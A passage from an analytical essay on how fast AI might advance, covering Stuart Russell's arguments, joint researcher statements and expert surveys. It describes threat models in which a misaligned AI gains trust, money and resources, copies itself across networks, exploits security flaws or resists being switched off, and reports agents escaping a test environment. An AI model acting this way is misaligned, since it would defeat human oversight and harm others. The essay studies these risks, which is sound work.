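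Slow progress might still make bad objectives easier to fix, because engineers could learn from each system's mistakes, as they do with cars, and might improve the objectives as fast as the machines improved. Russell's answer doesn't depend on fast progress. He doubts that people could foresee every bad way of achieving an objective, and he points to Tegmark's scenario in which a machine gradually gains economic and political control of the world while hardly anyone notices. This answer relies on a claim about how well people would watch and respond over many years, which Russell supports less well than his claims about objectives.

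Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want. Such a machine would let a person switch it off, because the person may be preventing something the machine did not know was bad. In a simplified mathematical model, the machine's incentive to allow this shrinks as it becomes more certain of the objective, and disappears when it is sure. To build AI this way, researchers would have to redo much of the field's foundations, which would take a long time.

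### Early work on a distant danger

Russell usually refuses to say when superintelligence will arrive, because earlier predictions have gone wrong, he expects no clear threshold, and he considers conceptual breakthroughs inherently unpredictable. He likes to quote John McCarthy, a founder of AI, who thought the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project" and that it would take between five and 500 years.

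At a World Economic Forum meeting in 2015, Russell agreed to give a forecast, strictly off the record, and said superintelligent AI would probably arrive in his children's lifetime. A newspaper published the story within two hours. In *Human Compatible* he gives a timeline of "say, eighty years", or until about the end of this century, and calls this considerably more conservative than the typical AI researcher's estimate. When Martin Ford interviewed him for *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), Russell again said "in his children's lifetime", this time about AGI. He admitted that this was a hedge, since medicine might extend his children's lives quite a bit.

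Russell expected a long wait because several breakthroughs were missing, including real understanding of language and the ability to plan over long periods. He told Ford that these had "nothing to do with bigger datasets or faster machines". That now looks wrong, at least for language. He wanted to see, for example, an AI that could read a chemistry textbook and then solve real exam problems, showing its derivations. Language models have since learned to solve such problems, and Bengio attributed most of GPT-4's improvement to more computing power, training and data. One of Russell's reasons for expecting a long wait therefore no longer holds, but his argument about objectives doesn't depend on it.

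Russell writes in the book that the reasons for concern "are not predicated on imminence". When to start work on a danger depends on both when it will arrive and how long a solution will take. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, fifty years after the book came out, nobody would suggest waiting until 2068 to start work.

Uncertainty about the date is a further reason to start early. On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the report the next morning and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell argues that if AI needed just one more idea of that kind, superintelligence could arrive quite suddenly, before people were prepared, though in 2019 he was fairly confident that it needed several. The story is better evidence that discoveries are unpredictable than that a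 takeoff would be fast, because Fermi's team didn't start the first reactor until December 1942, more than nine years after Szilard's idea.

Russell also argued in Edge that household robots and self-driving cars will need to share many human values, which he called a much more immediate reason for research into objectives. He gave Ford the example of a robot that cooks the family cat for dinner because it knows the cat's nutritional value but not its sentimental value. He thought one such incident would end the domestic robot industry. On this view, the research would be worth funding even if superintelligence never came.

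### What he says about an intelligence explosion

*Human Compatible* discusses intelligence explosions only after completing its argument about objectives, and gives them about two pages. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could improve its own design, and Russell adds that it probably would, since better hardware and software help with almost any objective. He finds an intelligence explosion plausible by analogy with a chemical explosion, in which each reaction releases enough energy to start more than one other reaction.

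Russell also allows for diminishing returns, and says he sees no obvious way to prove that an explosion must happen. In a note that refers readers to Yudkowsky's 2013 paper, he supposes that a 16 per cent improvement in intelligence produces a machine that can make an 8 per cent improvement, which produces one that can make a 4 per cent improvement, and so on. Compounded, these gains approach a limit about 36 per cent above the starting level.

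Russell then argues that diminishing returns should not reassure anyone much. If they stalled a superhuman machine's efforts to improve itself, they would have stalled humans sooner, and humans could never have built a superintelligence. He accepts that this is logically possible but would not bet the future of the human race on it.

The reply covers only the case where returns shrink so quickly that progress stops. Returns can also be too weak for an explosion but strong enough to reach superintelligence eventually, as they might be with a returns parameter a little below 1. Russell's problem with objectives would still apply to that superintelligence.

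Russell, following Bostrom, describes a hard takeoff as an astronomical rise in intelligence within days or weeks. If this happened before people had learned to control machines only slightly cleverer than themselves, he says, they would have no time left to learn, and "the game would be over". A ten-year takeoff would give people longer to solve the problem of control, but they would still have to solve it.

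Elsewhere in the book, Russell asks whether an intelligence explosion could be safe, a question he notes MIRI's researchers had studied. If the first machine in the series knew what its owner wanted, it would have a reason to build that knowledge into its successor, and if it were unsure, it could pass on its uncertainty. But it would struggle to predict the behaviour of a machine more advanced than itself. Researchers also lack a clear mathematical definition of what it means for a real machine to have a purpose, so they cannot yet prove that a purpose would carry over from one machine to the next.

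### The machine that learns to read

Russell told Ford that once an AGI gets past kindergarten reading level, it "will shoot beyond anything that ...". This is his most dramatic remark about speed, and it does not involve self-improvement. Ford printed it at the head of the chapter, where it looks like Russell's main prediction.

Russell estimates that people have written 150 million books. Someone who read one a week would need nearly three million years to finish them. He thinks a machine that could understand them would need a few hours, because it could read them largely in parallel and its owners could always add chips. The machine would gain an enormous amount of knowledge very suddenly without changing its own design.

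In the same interview, though, he said there would be no "single finishing line". He expected machines to overtake people at one kind of task after another and to have very "spiky" abilities, and he did not think an early AGI could learn everything about how the world works or control it. The book adds that the need for experiments would limit how fast even a superhuman scientist could learn. To find out whether a drug cures a cancer in an animal, a human or machine scientist must inject the animal and wait several weeks, or build a simulation, which also requires experiments. Russell expects machines to run many experiments at once and make science much faster, but he thinks instantaneous discoveries are unlikely.

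Language models have since roughly tested Russell's kindergarten remark. By late 2022 ChatGPT could read far above that level and draw on a wider range of facts than any one person. Bengio found that it was still weak at slow, deliberate reasoning. Russell was right that reading would bring superhuman breadth, but a machine could have that breadth and still be worse than people at many other things.

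The feedback loop that Russell described as already under way was commercial. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Russell, Dewey and Tegmark wrote of a "virtuous cycle" that begins once a technology makes money. Small improvements in performance are then worth a lot, so companies invest more in research. This loop could shorten timelines considerably while people still did all the research.

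### After ChatGPT

Russell's later comments put more weight on speed. Asked on a World Economic Forum podcast why he had signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, he said that the technology was moving very fast and that governments tend to move very slowly. That gap would be a concern with any rapid progress, even without an intelligence explosion.

In a 2025 podcast interview, Russell discussed a remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that we may already be past the "event horizon" of AI takeoff. An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from which nothing can return. According to TeamDay's *Stuart Russell*, a summary of the interview, Russell took Altman to mean that we are already caught in the gravitational pull. This is a claim about whether anyone can still turn back rather than how fast AI will advance, and it was Altman's claim, which Russell was interpreting.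 Two segments of the interview are titled "AI Will Be Able to Train Itself" and "The Fast Takeoff Is Coming", so Russell and his host evidently talked about AI improving AI, but the titles are weak evidence of how likely he thinks a fast takeoff is.

### Is Russell a defender of the singularity hypothesis?

Thorstad thinks so, citing *Human Compatible*, and there is some support for the label. Russell co-signed the sentence about an explosive transition, improved on Good's argument and tried to show that diminishing returns offer little reassurance. He also describes the arrival of superintelligent AI as "a discontinuity" in our civilisation, which is close to Thorstad's wording for the end point of the hypothesis.

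Thorstad's hypothesis is that a sustained acceleration *will* happen, while Russell says only that an explosion could. Russell also doubts that general intelligence will ever be strictly measurable on a linear scale, which fits poorly with defending a claim about its growth rate. He takes an explosion seriously but built his case so that it doesn't need one. Thorstad's objections to sustained acceleration therefore don't affect most of Russell's case, though they count against its most urgent version, in which people have only days or weeks to solve the problem of control.

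The label matters because people cite Russell as an authority. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) said *Human Compatible* was valuable partly as proof that top scientists now thought AI safety worth writing books about. It said Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had previously served this purpose, but that Russell's book did so better because it was more recent and Russell had more standing in the field. Russell endorses Bostrom's worry that people could lose control of a superintelligence, but not his view that a takeoff lasting decades is improbable.

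## What joint statements by researchers assume about speed

Russell, Bengio and Hinton differ in what they have said about takeoff, but all three have signed some of the same documents, along with many academics who have never published a forecast. These documents suggest that a large group of researchers would publicly endorse only very limited claims about speed. Several give a rough timeline, but neither the open letters nor the fullest academic paper gives a figure for how long AI would take to get from human level to far beyond it.

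### Two statements from 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. By early May it had 27,565 signatures, including Bengio's and Russell's.

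The letter's case for urgency is mostly about the present. It says AI systems are "now becoming human-competitive at general tasks" and labs are in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their creators can understand or predict. It raises the more distant danger only as a question, asking whether people should develop minds that "might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and "eventually" leaves the date open. The letter doesn't mention AI improving itself. The closest it comes to describing a discontinuity is a complaint about "unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities". Emergent capabilities are abilities that appear as models grow although nobody designed them, and they can surprise developers without being far above the trend.

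The letter's signatories assumed that AI was advancing faster than institutions could adapt, which is compatible with almost any view of takeoff. They also asked whether machines should spread propaganda on a large scale and replace people in fulfilling jobs, so someone could have signed the letter without thinking about superintelligence.

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to the New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*, more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed.

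The sentence has no date, rate or mechanism. Its comparisons don't indicate a speed either, since a nuclear war could be over in hours and a pandemic can last for years. The organisers kept it short to make it easier for people to voice concern about the most severe risks. It is good evidence that eminent scientists took extinction seriously, but it doesn't show how fast they expected AI to advance.

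### The *Science* paper

A year later, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) gave an actual argument. The paper appeared in *Science* and has 25 authors, most of them university professors. They include Russell, the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Dawn Song, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. They call it a consensus paper, and co-authors presumably read a text more closely than people who sign a letter, so it deserves more weight than the 2023 statements.

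The authors first acknowledge that current systems lack important abilities and that nobody knows how long these will take to develop. But they ask readers to take seriously the possibility that "highly powerful generalist AI systems", able to outperform people in many critical domains, will arrive "within the current decade or the next". Counted from 2024, that means by about the end of 2039. They give no probability, so someone who put the chance at one in ten could have agreed to the sentence as easily as someone who put it at nine in ten.

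They support the timeline with trends in AI's inputs. Investment in training the leading models was tripling every year, and technology companies had enough cash to make their latest training runs 100 to 1,000 times larger. If spending kept tripling, the companies would reach those limits in about four to six years, between 2028 and 2030. Chips were also becoming 1.4 times as cost-effective each year, and training algorithms 2.5 times as efficient. The authors do not multiply the three figures, but together these imply about 10.5 times as much effective computing power every year, falling to 3.5 times once spending levelled off. This is ordinary, predictable exponential growth, and it requires no sudden jump or increase in the growth rate.

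The paper does include a feedback loop. The authors write that "progress in AI also enables faster AI progress", because developers increasingly use AI to automate programming, data collection and chip design. By the definitions used here, this is at least a weak form of recursive self-improvement. But the authors don't estimate how strong the loop is or say whether it will keep strengthening. A reader who expects one of the three non-explosive futures that Toner and colleagues describe could accept this claim about feedback, since all three also involve AI doing a good deal of AI research.

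Bengio and colleagues also see "no fundamental reason for AI progress to slow or halt at human-level abilities". They point out that AI already beats people at strategy games and at predicting how proteins fold. AI systems can also act faster than people, absorb more knowledge, communicate at higher bandwidth and run as millions of copies. This argument is similar to Hinton's about digital networks, and neither includes an estimate of how fast AI would advance beyond human level.

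The authors go further in the section on governance, where they write that AI could "progress explosively" and that governments need measures to prepare for "sudden AI breakthroughs". They don't argue for either possibility. They list the first among the ways AI differs from other technologies, and mention the second as something regulators should be ready for. Elsewhere they write that unforeseen capabilities "appear spontaneously" as developers scale up their systems, and that people often discover these only after deployment. This is closer to a discontinuity, but it concerns particular abilities rather than overall intelligence. The authors seem to want precautions against a fast or sudden takeoff without expecting readers to believe one will happen.

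Their account of how people might lose control doesn't require an intelligence explosion either. An AI system might pursue the wrong goal because its training rewarded something slightly different from what its developers intended, which is the problem Russell describes with objectives. It could then win people's trust, acquire money, copy itself across computer networks and exploit security flaws. It would have to be very capable to do all this, but it could have gained those capabilities gradually.

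The authors add that AI will not need to plot for influence "if it is freely handed over". Once AI is faster and cheaper than human workers, a company that has people check every decision will lose business to one that does not. Governments and armies face similar pressure. "Faster" here means how quickly an AI does its job, not how quickly AI improves, so people could give up control this way over thirty years as easily as over three.

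The paper's central proposal for regulation is a set of policies that "automatically trigger when AI hits certain capability milestones". Strict requirements take effect if AI advances quickly and relax if progress slows. The policies are meant to be politically feasible "despite disagreement and uncertainty about AI timelines", and they are cleverly designed for that purpose. A legislator who expects human-level AI in 2030 and one who expects it in 2070 can vote for the same law, because the second would expect its strictest parts not to affect constituents for decades.

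### Red lines and a prohibition

Two months before the *Science* paper, scientists from China and the West met in Beijing at one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and agreed on its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Hinton and Yao both signed it, according to the *International Dialogues on AI Safety* page of FAR.AI, a safety research organisation. The statement warns of catastrophic or even existential risks "within our lifetimes", a phrase vague enough to cover most timelines.

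One of IDAIS's five red lines is that no AI should be able to "copy or improve itself" without explicit human approval and help, which includes creating new systems of similar or greater ability. This rules out the ability as well as the act, so a system that could build its successor alone would cross the line even if it never did so. Because people must help as well as approve, a manager's approval would not be enough if AI did the research from start to finish.

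The red line forbids exact copying as well as self-improvement, so it does not necessarily rest on a premise from the intelligence-explosion tradition. A copy is no cleverer than the original, but a million copies might be uncontrollable even if none of them ever improved. The concern is at least partly about AI spreading or changing without permission, at whatever speed.

The group met again in Venice that September. Participants thought highly capable AI was likely "in the coming decades" but possible "imminently", according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). Given this wide range, they proposed international agreements on emergency preparedness. They also wanted developers to show national authorities that their systems would not cross the Beijing red lines, as Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* describes.

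In October 2025 Bengio and Russell backed a much blunter demand, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. It has since gathered more than 71,000 signatures. An introductory note mentions "the coming decade" only as the period in which leading companies aim to build superintelligence. Someone who expected the companies to fail could still have signed because they thought the companies should not be trying.

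### Self-improvement in the texts of 2026

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe three plausible paths to 2030. Progress could slow or level off because of shortages of data or energy, continue at its current rate, or "accelerate dramatically", for instance if AI begins to speed up AI research. The breadth of the group helps to explain why they don't choose between these paths in the summary. The writers included Tom Davidson, who works on models of the software intelligence explosion, and Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton computer scientist known for doubting such forecasts. Hinton and Russell were among the senior advisers. According to a disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of any of them, including Bengio, who chaired it.

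The July text *Pacing the Frontier* is the only one of the open letters and statements to focus on automated AI research. The signatories wrote that leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". They saw a "real risk" that capabilities would then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make slowing down possible, but didn't yet ask anyone to slow down.

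All 1,134 initial signatories of this letter worked at companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), so the letter is not evidence about academics. A copy of the list, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. These employees may well know more than professors about how much research AI already does, but they also have a commercial interest in the belief that their products will soon become extraordinarily powerful. The two groups overlap, since Dawn Song and Anca Dragan, who co-wrote the *Science* paper, signed as vice-presidents of Meta and Google respectively.

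*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), from the same month, had more academic involvement. More than 100 contributors from universities, companies and governments helped to prepare this research agenda, and Bengio, Russell, Yao and Song sat on its steering committee. The agenda includes ways to measure how far companies have automated AI research, but its definition of loss of control also covers people passively ceding it and AI gradually gaining economic, cultural and political influence. It also reports that new models had already caused an abrupt increase, of more than 1,000 per cent, in the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software. This jump in output could have come from a fairly modest gain in ability, if that gain made the models good enough to be useful for the job.

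Two months later, Bengio, Hinton and 20 co-authors, including Chan and Winter, published the paper on intelligence explosions. The joint texts Bengio and Hinton had signed before then either treated rapid self-improvement as one possibility among several or did not mention it.

| Text | Timeline | Takeoff speed | Discontinuity | Self-improvement | Request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, March 2023 | AI "now becoming human-competitive" | No statement | "Emergent capabilities", at most a hint | No statement | Pause of at least six months |
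| *Statement on AI Risk*, May 2023 | No statement | No statement | No statement | No statement | Make extinction risk "a global priority" |
| *Consensus Statement on Red Lines*, March 2024 | Catastrophe possible "within our lifetimes" | No statement | No statement | AI must not "copy or improve itself" without people | Red lines, and registration of large models |
| *Managing extreme AI risks*, May 2024 | Possible "within the current decade or the next" | Could "progress explosively"; no length given | Prepare for "sudden AI breakthroughs" | AI progress "enables faster AI progress" | Rules that tighten at capability milestones |
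| *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | "In the coming decade", as the companies' goal | No statement | No statement | No statement | Prohibition until there is consensus on safety and public support |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, summary, February 2026 | Path to 2030 is "uncertain" | Progress could "accelerate dramatically" | Not one of the three paths described | A possible cause of the acceleration | None |
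| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 (company employees) | Companies "could be close" to automating AI research | Real risk that capability "rapidly accelerates" | No statement | The cause of the acceleration | Tools for slowing down if necessary |

### How much time the policies need

Rules that tighten at a milestone work only if regulators can notice the milestone and act before the danger arrives. Suppose a regulator tests the leading models every three months and needs another three to enforce a new requirement. In the worst case, six months pass between the milestone and enforcement. That leaves eighteen months if an AI that nobody can control arrives two years after the milestone, but if it arrives after three weeks, the regulator may not have run the next test.

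Such rules can still help against a hard takeoff, because legislators can choose an earlier milestone. In the invented 2060 world, AI goes from human level to vast superiority in three weeks, but the four doublings before human level take 315 days. A rule that took effect four doublings before human level would give the regulator more than ten months. Its usefulness depends on the time from the trigger to the danger, which can be long even when the takeoff is short, provided that progress before the takeoff is smooth.

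A discontinuity would be much harder to handle. If a new algorithm carried AI past several milestones in one training run, every trigger would go off at once, after the run had finished. "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress," the paper in *Science*, seems to anticipate this difficulty. It calls for large safety margins, because tests can reveal dangerous abilities but can't reliably rule them out. It also calls for outside auditors to have access from the start of a model's development, and for developers to show that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits. These measures depend less on reacting quickly, so the package as a whole makes sense for someone unsure about takeoff, although its central mechanism, the triggers, still assumes some warning.

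A prohibition requires no reaction time, because it applies before anyone sees a warning sign. Someone who expects a takeoff of three weeks could support it, and so could someone who expects one of thirty years but doubts that scientists will have learned to control superintelligence by then. But the speed of takeoff does affect enforcement. The October 2025 statement would prohibit superintelligence, not human-level AI. If a company could get from human-level AI to superintelligence within weeks on computers it already owned, inspectors would have to stop it well before it reached superintelligence. They would then need to decide where to intervene, much as they would with a trigger.

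The requests in *Pacing the Frontier* assume that there is some time now and perhaps very little later. In a comment published with the letter, Song wrote that deliberate pacing "cannot be safely invented in the middle of a crisis" and that societies should therefore build the means for it before they need them. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a dilemma that makes this hard for governments. If they act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, and if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. A faster takeoff makes waiting more dangerous without improving the evidence available beforehand.

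### What a signature cannot show

People can sign the same text for different reasons. The organisers of the pause letter conceded within days, in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), that "not all our signatories agree with us a hundred percent". The letter's signatories included Nate Soares of MIRI and Gary Marcus, a psychologist well known for criticising the idea that larger language models would lead to general intelligence.

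Bengio and Russell gave different reasons for supporting the superintelligence statement, according to The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*. Bengio again stressed how soon AI might surpass most people. Russell wrote that the proposal was not a ban "in the usual sense" but simply a requirement for adequate safety measures, a reason that doesn't depend on how soon superintelligence arrives.

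The 70 public comments on *Pacing the Frontier* vary even more. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a race towards an intelligence explosion and compared it to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, as Yudkowsky had. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the pace was dangerous yet, but thought automated research might make it dangerous within a couple of years. Michael Tontchev of Meta expected superhuman AI in three to ten years. Others wrote mainly about competition between companies or with China. O'Callahan (2026), in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, gave as his reason simply that he agreed with the statement.

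Some of this variety was intended. Soares complained that "emerging risks" could mean either the problems companies already had or machines replacing humanity. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that the wording was "maximally ambiguous on purpose" and defended it on the grounds that a more explicit letter would have attracted fewer signatures. The timing may have mattered too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that, a week before the letter, OpenAI had revealed that its own agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two other companies. Employees alarmed by that incident had a reason to sign that did not depend on any forecast.

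Hinton's signature on a sentence that doesn't mention takeoff doesn't show whether he expected a fast or a slow one. Organisers who want hundreds of signatures have good reason to leave out any premise that some potential signatories would dispute, and takeoff speed is an obvious candidate. The omission does show that signatories could support a six-month pause, a red line or a prohibition without agreeing on how long a takeoff would last.

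## Surveys and interviews of AI researchers

Several groups have used questionnaires to ask directly about takeoff speed, a topic that open letters can leave out. Their respondents include thousands of AI researchers who have never made a public forecast.

### What AI authors expected in 2023

AI Impacts ran the largest of these surveys in October 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They emailed people who had published the year before at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, and offered them $50 to take part. They reached about 18,500 working addresses and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15 per cent. A journal published the results only in October 2025, but they show what researchers thought less than a year after the release of ChatGPT.

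The main question about timelines was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace and colleagues combined the answers and got a 10 per cent chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047.

They also asked respondents to assess an argument much like Good's: if AI systems do nearly all research and development, their improvements will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and this loop could make technology advance more than ten times faster in less than five years. The median respondent thought there was "about even chance" that the argument was broadly correct. The median respondent also gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60 per cent chance that it would be within thirty years.

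The question about vastly better AI comes closest to takeoff speed as defined here. A hard takeoff would have to happen within two years of HLMI, so the typical respondent's answer implies at most a 10 per cent chance of one. Estimates for the years between two and thirty are guesswork, but if the probability rises fairly steadily, it passes 50 per cent roughly two decades after HLMI. Bostrom would call that a slow takeoff. The period also starts late, because HLMI is already better than human workers at everything.

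A respondent could consistently think the feedback argument is about as likely as not to be right and still doubt that vastly superhuman AI would follow within two years. The argument allows the feedback loop up to five years to take effect, and even progress at ten times the old pace could take longer than two years to produce such AI. If vastly superhuman AI were a century away at the old pace, it would be a decade away at ten times that pace.

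About half of the AI researchers surveyed gave the feedback-loop argument a more than 40 per cent chance of being right. People often misreport this as 53 per cent of researchers thinking an intelligence explosion at least 50 per cent likely. Respondents chose between five ranges, and the 53 per cent includes everyone who chose the middle range of 41 to 60 per cent, so it would include someone who put the chance at 42 per cent. Respondents were also judging an argument that starts from AI doing nearly all research, not predicting that an explosion will happen. Grace and colleagues conclude that the median participant did not overall expect an intelligence explosion but took the possibility seriously.

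### How much depends on the wording

Half of the respondents gave the number of years until HLMI would be 10, 50 or 90 per cent likely. The other half gave the probability of HLMI within a fixed number of years. The first group's answers implied an even chance of HLMI in 17 years, and the second group's in 34. Respondents were assigned to the groups at random, so the difference came from the wording of the question.

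Grace and colleagues found a bigger effect when they asked another subset about jobs. Respondents gave an even chance of full automation of all jobs only by 2116, 69 years later than for all tasks, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, or very nearly. They also expected AI to be able to replace AI researchers later than HLMI would arrive, although HLMI by definition does everything an AI researcher does. When asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, they most often suggested jobs in computing and mathematics.

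This inconsistency affects the answers about takeoff too. Respondents who expect AI research to be one of the last things automated will not expect a feedback loop to start before then. But the same population answered the question about the loop on the assumption that AI was already doing nearly all research. The even-chance answer may therefore apply to a situation that many respondents thought very remote.

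*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, adds that nobody can check how well calibrated experts are about AGI, because it has not happened before. It also warns that people optimistic about AI's potential may be overrepresented among those who work on it.

Grace and colleagues compared samples of respondents and non-respondents to check whether the two groups differed. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were somewhat less likely to take part. The largest difference was among people working in industry, who were 61 per cent as common among respondents as among non-respondents. The survey therefore leans towards academics, which suits a comparison with researchers outside AI companies but makes it a weaker guide to opinion inside them.

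### Changes since 2016

AI Impacts had put many of the same questions to smaller groups in 2016 and 2022.

| Median or combined answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year with a 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Feedback argument broadly correct | Even chance | Even chance | Even chance |
| Vastly superhuman AI within 2 years of HLMI | 10% | 10% | 10% |
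| Vastly superhuman AI within 30 years of HLMI | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Share wanting more priority for AI safety research | 49% | 68% | 70% |

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included ChatGPT's release, the even-odds date for HLMI moved thirteen years earlier, while the typical view of takeoff did not change. Bengio and Hinton had shortened their timelines in spring 2023, also without saying much about takeoff. The wider field seems to have reacted in the same way but less dramatically, since even the latest date in Bengio's mid-2023 range for superhuman AI was four years before the 2023 survey's even-odds date for HLMI.

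Respondents' concern did not track their forecasts of when HLMI would arrive. Their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5 per cent in all three surveys. The share who put it at 10 per cent or more fell from 48 to 38 per cent between 2022 and 2023, even as the expected date of HLMI moved much closer. Support for safety research rose by nearly twenty points between 2016 and 2022, while the expected date moved by only one year.

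Timelines may still affect how concerned researchers are. Respondents rated how good or bad HLMI would be in the long run, assuming it would exist at some point, so someone who moved the date from 2060 to 2047 had no particular reason to change their answer. Different people also took part each time, and the 2023 survey covered more venues.

### Which beliefs go together

The median answers in 2023 were that HLMI would arrive in the 2040s, that a very fast takeoff was unlikely, and that the chance of something like extinction was one in twenty. No single respondent may hold all three views, so the medians don't establish that researchers worry without expecting a fast takeoff.

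The median answers to a survey don't show whether the researchers who most expect an intelligence explosion are also the most worried about extinction. Suppose three researchers put the chance of an explosion at 10, 50 and 90 per cent, and the chance of extinction at 1, 5 and 20 per cent. The medians are 50 and 5 per cent whether the researcher who answered 20 per cent for extinction answered 90 or 10 per cent for an explosion. Only the individual answers can distinguish these cases.

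Grace and colleagues break down the answers about outcomes by region, seniority, sector and how much thought respondents had given to the subject, but not by belief in a fast takeoff. No one else seems to have published that breakdown either. Their anonymised data is online, so someone could attempt it for the respondents who saw both questions.

The results are inconsistent when broken down by how much respondents had thought about the subject. In one table, 71 per cent of those who had thought a lot about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines put the chance of extremely bad outcomes above 10 per cent, compared with 34 per cent of those who had thought little. In another, the median was 5 per cent both for people who had thought more and for people who had thought less. If 71 per cent of a group answered above 10, its median can't be 5, so either the tables define the groups differently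 or one of them is wrong. On a separate question about extinction, the median was 9 per cent for those who had thought more and 5 per cent for those who had thought less. People who have thought more about the subject are probably somewhat more concerned, though this may be partly because worried people choose to think about it more.

A better clue comes from a question in which Grace and colleagues summarised Russell's argument, including the line "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", and asked whether it pointed to an important problem. In 2023, 54 per cent called the problem very important or among the most important in the field, and 57 per cent thought it harder than other problems in AI. They did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. The argument has no premise about takeoff, so respondents could accept it without having a view on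 takeoff. Their lack of urgency would make sense if they expected HLMI to be decades away.

The respondents also disagreed about whether slower progress would be better. When asked what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35 per cent chose a slower rate and 39 per cent a faster one. Many of them evidently did not see speed itself as the main danger.

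In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field compared beliefs within individuals by asking 111 people, mostly academics, how far they agreed with nine statements. Forty-two per cent agreed that "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", and Field reports that agreement with this statement was highly correlated with other beliefs. On a scale from 1 to 5, safety researchers' agreement averaged 1.86 and academics' 3.18. At least among these respondents, those who thought AGI was distant tended to be less concerned, as was true of Bengio before ChatGPT.

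However, 77 per cent also agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Since 42 and 77 add up to 119, at least 19 per cent of the sample must have agreed with both statements. They may have been thinking of catastrophes caused by AI well short of AGI, which Field defined as AI better at science and engineering research than the best human scientists, or they may have thought that the concern should fall to others.

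Field's survey does not settle the question about takeoff, because none of its nine statements mentions it. Only a tenth of the people invited took part, and most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship programme on AI risk that Field also belonged to. The clearest division he found was over what kind of thing AI would be, and either side's view is compatible with any takeoff speed. People who expected a tool without goals of its own tended to think that its users could switch it off and that others overstated the risk, while people who expected drives such as self-preservation to emerge were more worried.

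### A panel that forecasts every month

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how well people predict events, has surveyed experts more recently. Its white paper *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) sets out the plan for LEAP, a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists and other experts. The institute puts the same questions to members of the public and to "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

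The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts collected between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms very good professionals at nearly all their non-physical work and costs at most five times as much as they do. The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance of AGI before 2100. If it did arrive by then, the median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065.

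The 2050 date therefore leaves out the 20 per cent chance that AGI does not arrive this century. With that included, the overall chance reaches 50 per cent when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 per cent, which would be in about 2057. That is ten years later than the AI Impacts date, even though LEAP's definition requires no physical work and its panel had seen two and a half more years of progress. But the two groups of experts are different, and question wording shifted the AI Impacts results by more than ten years.

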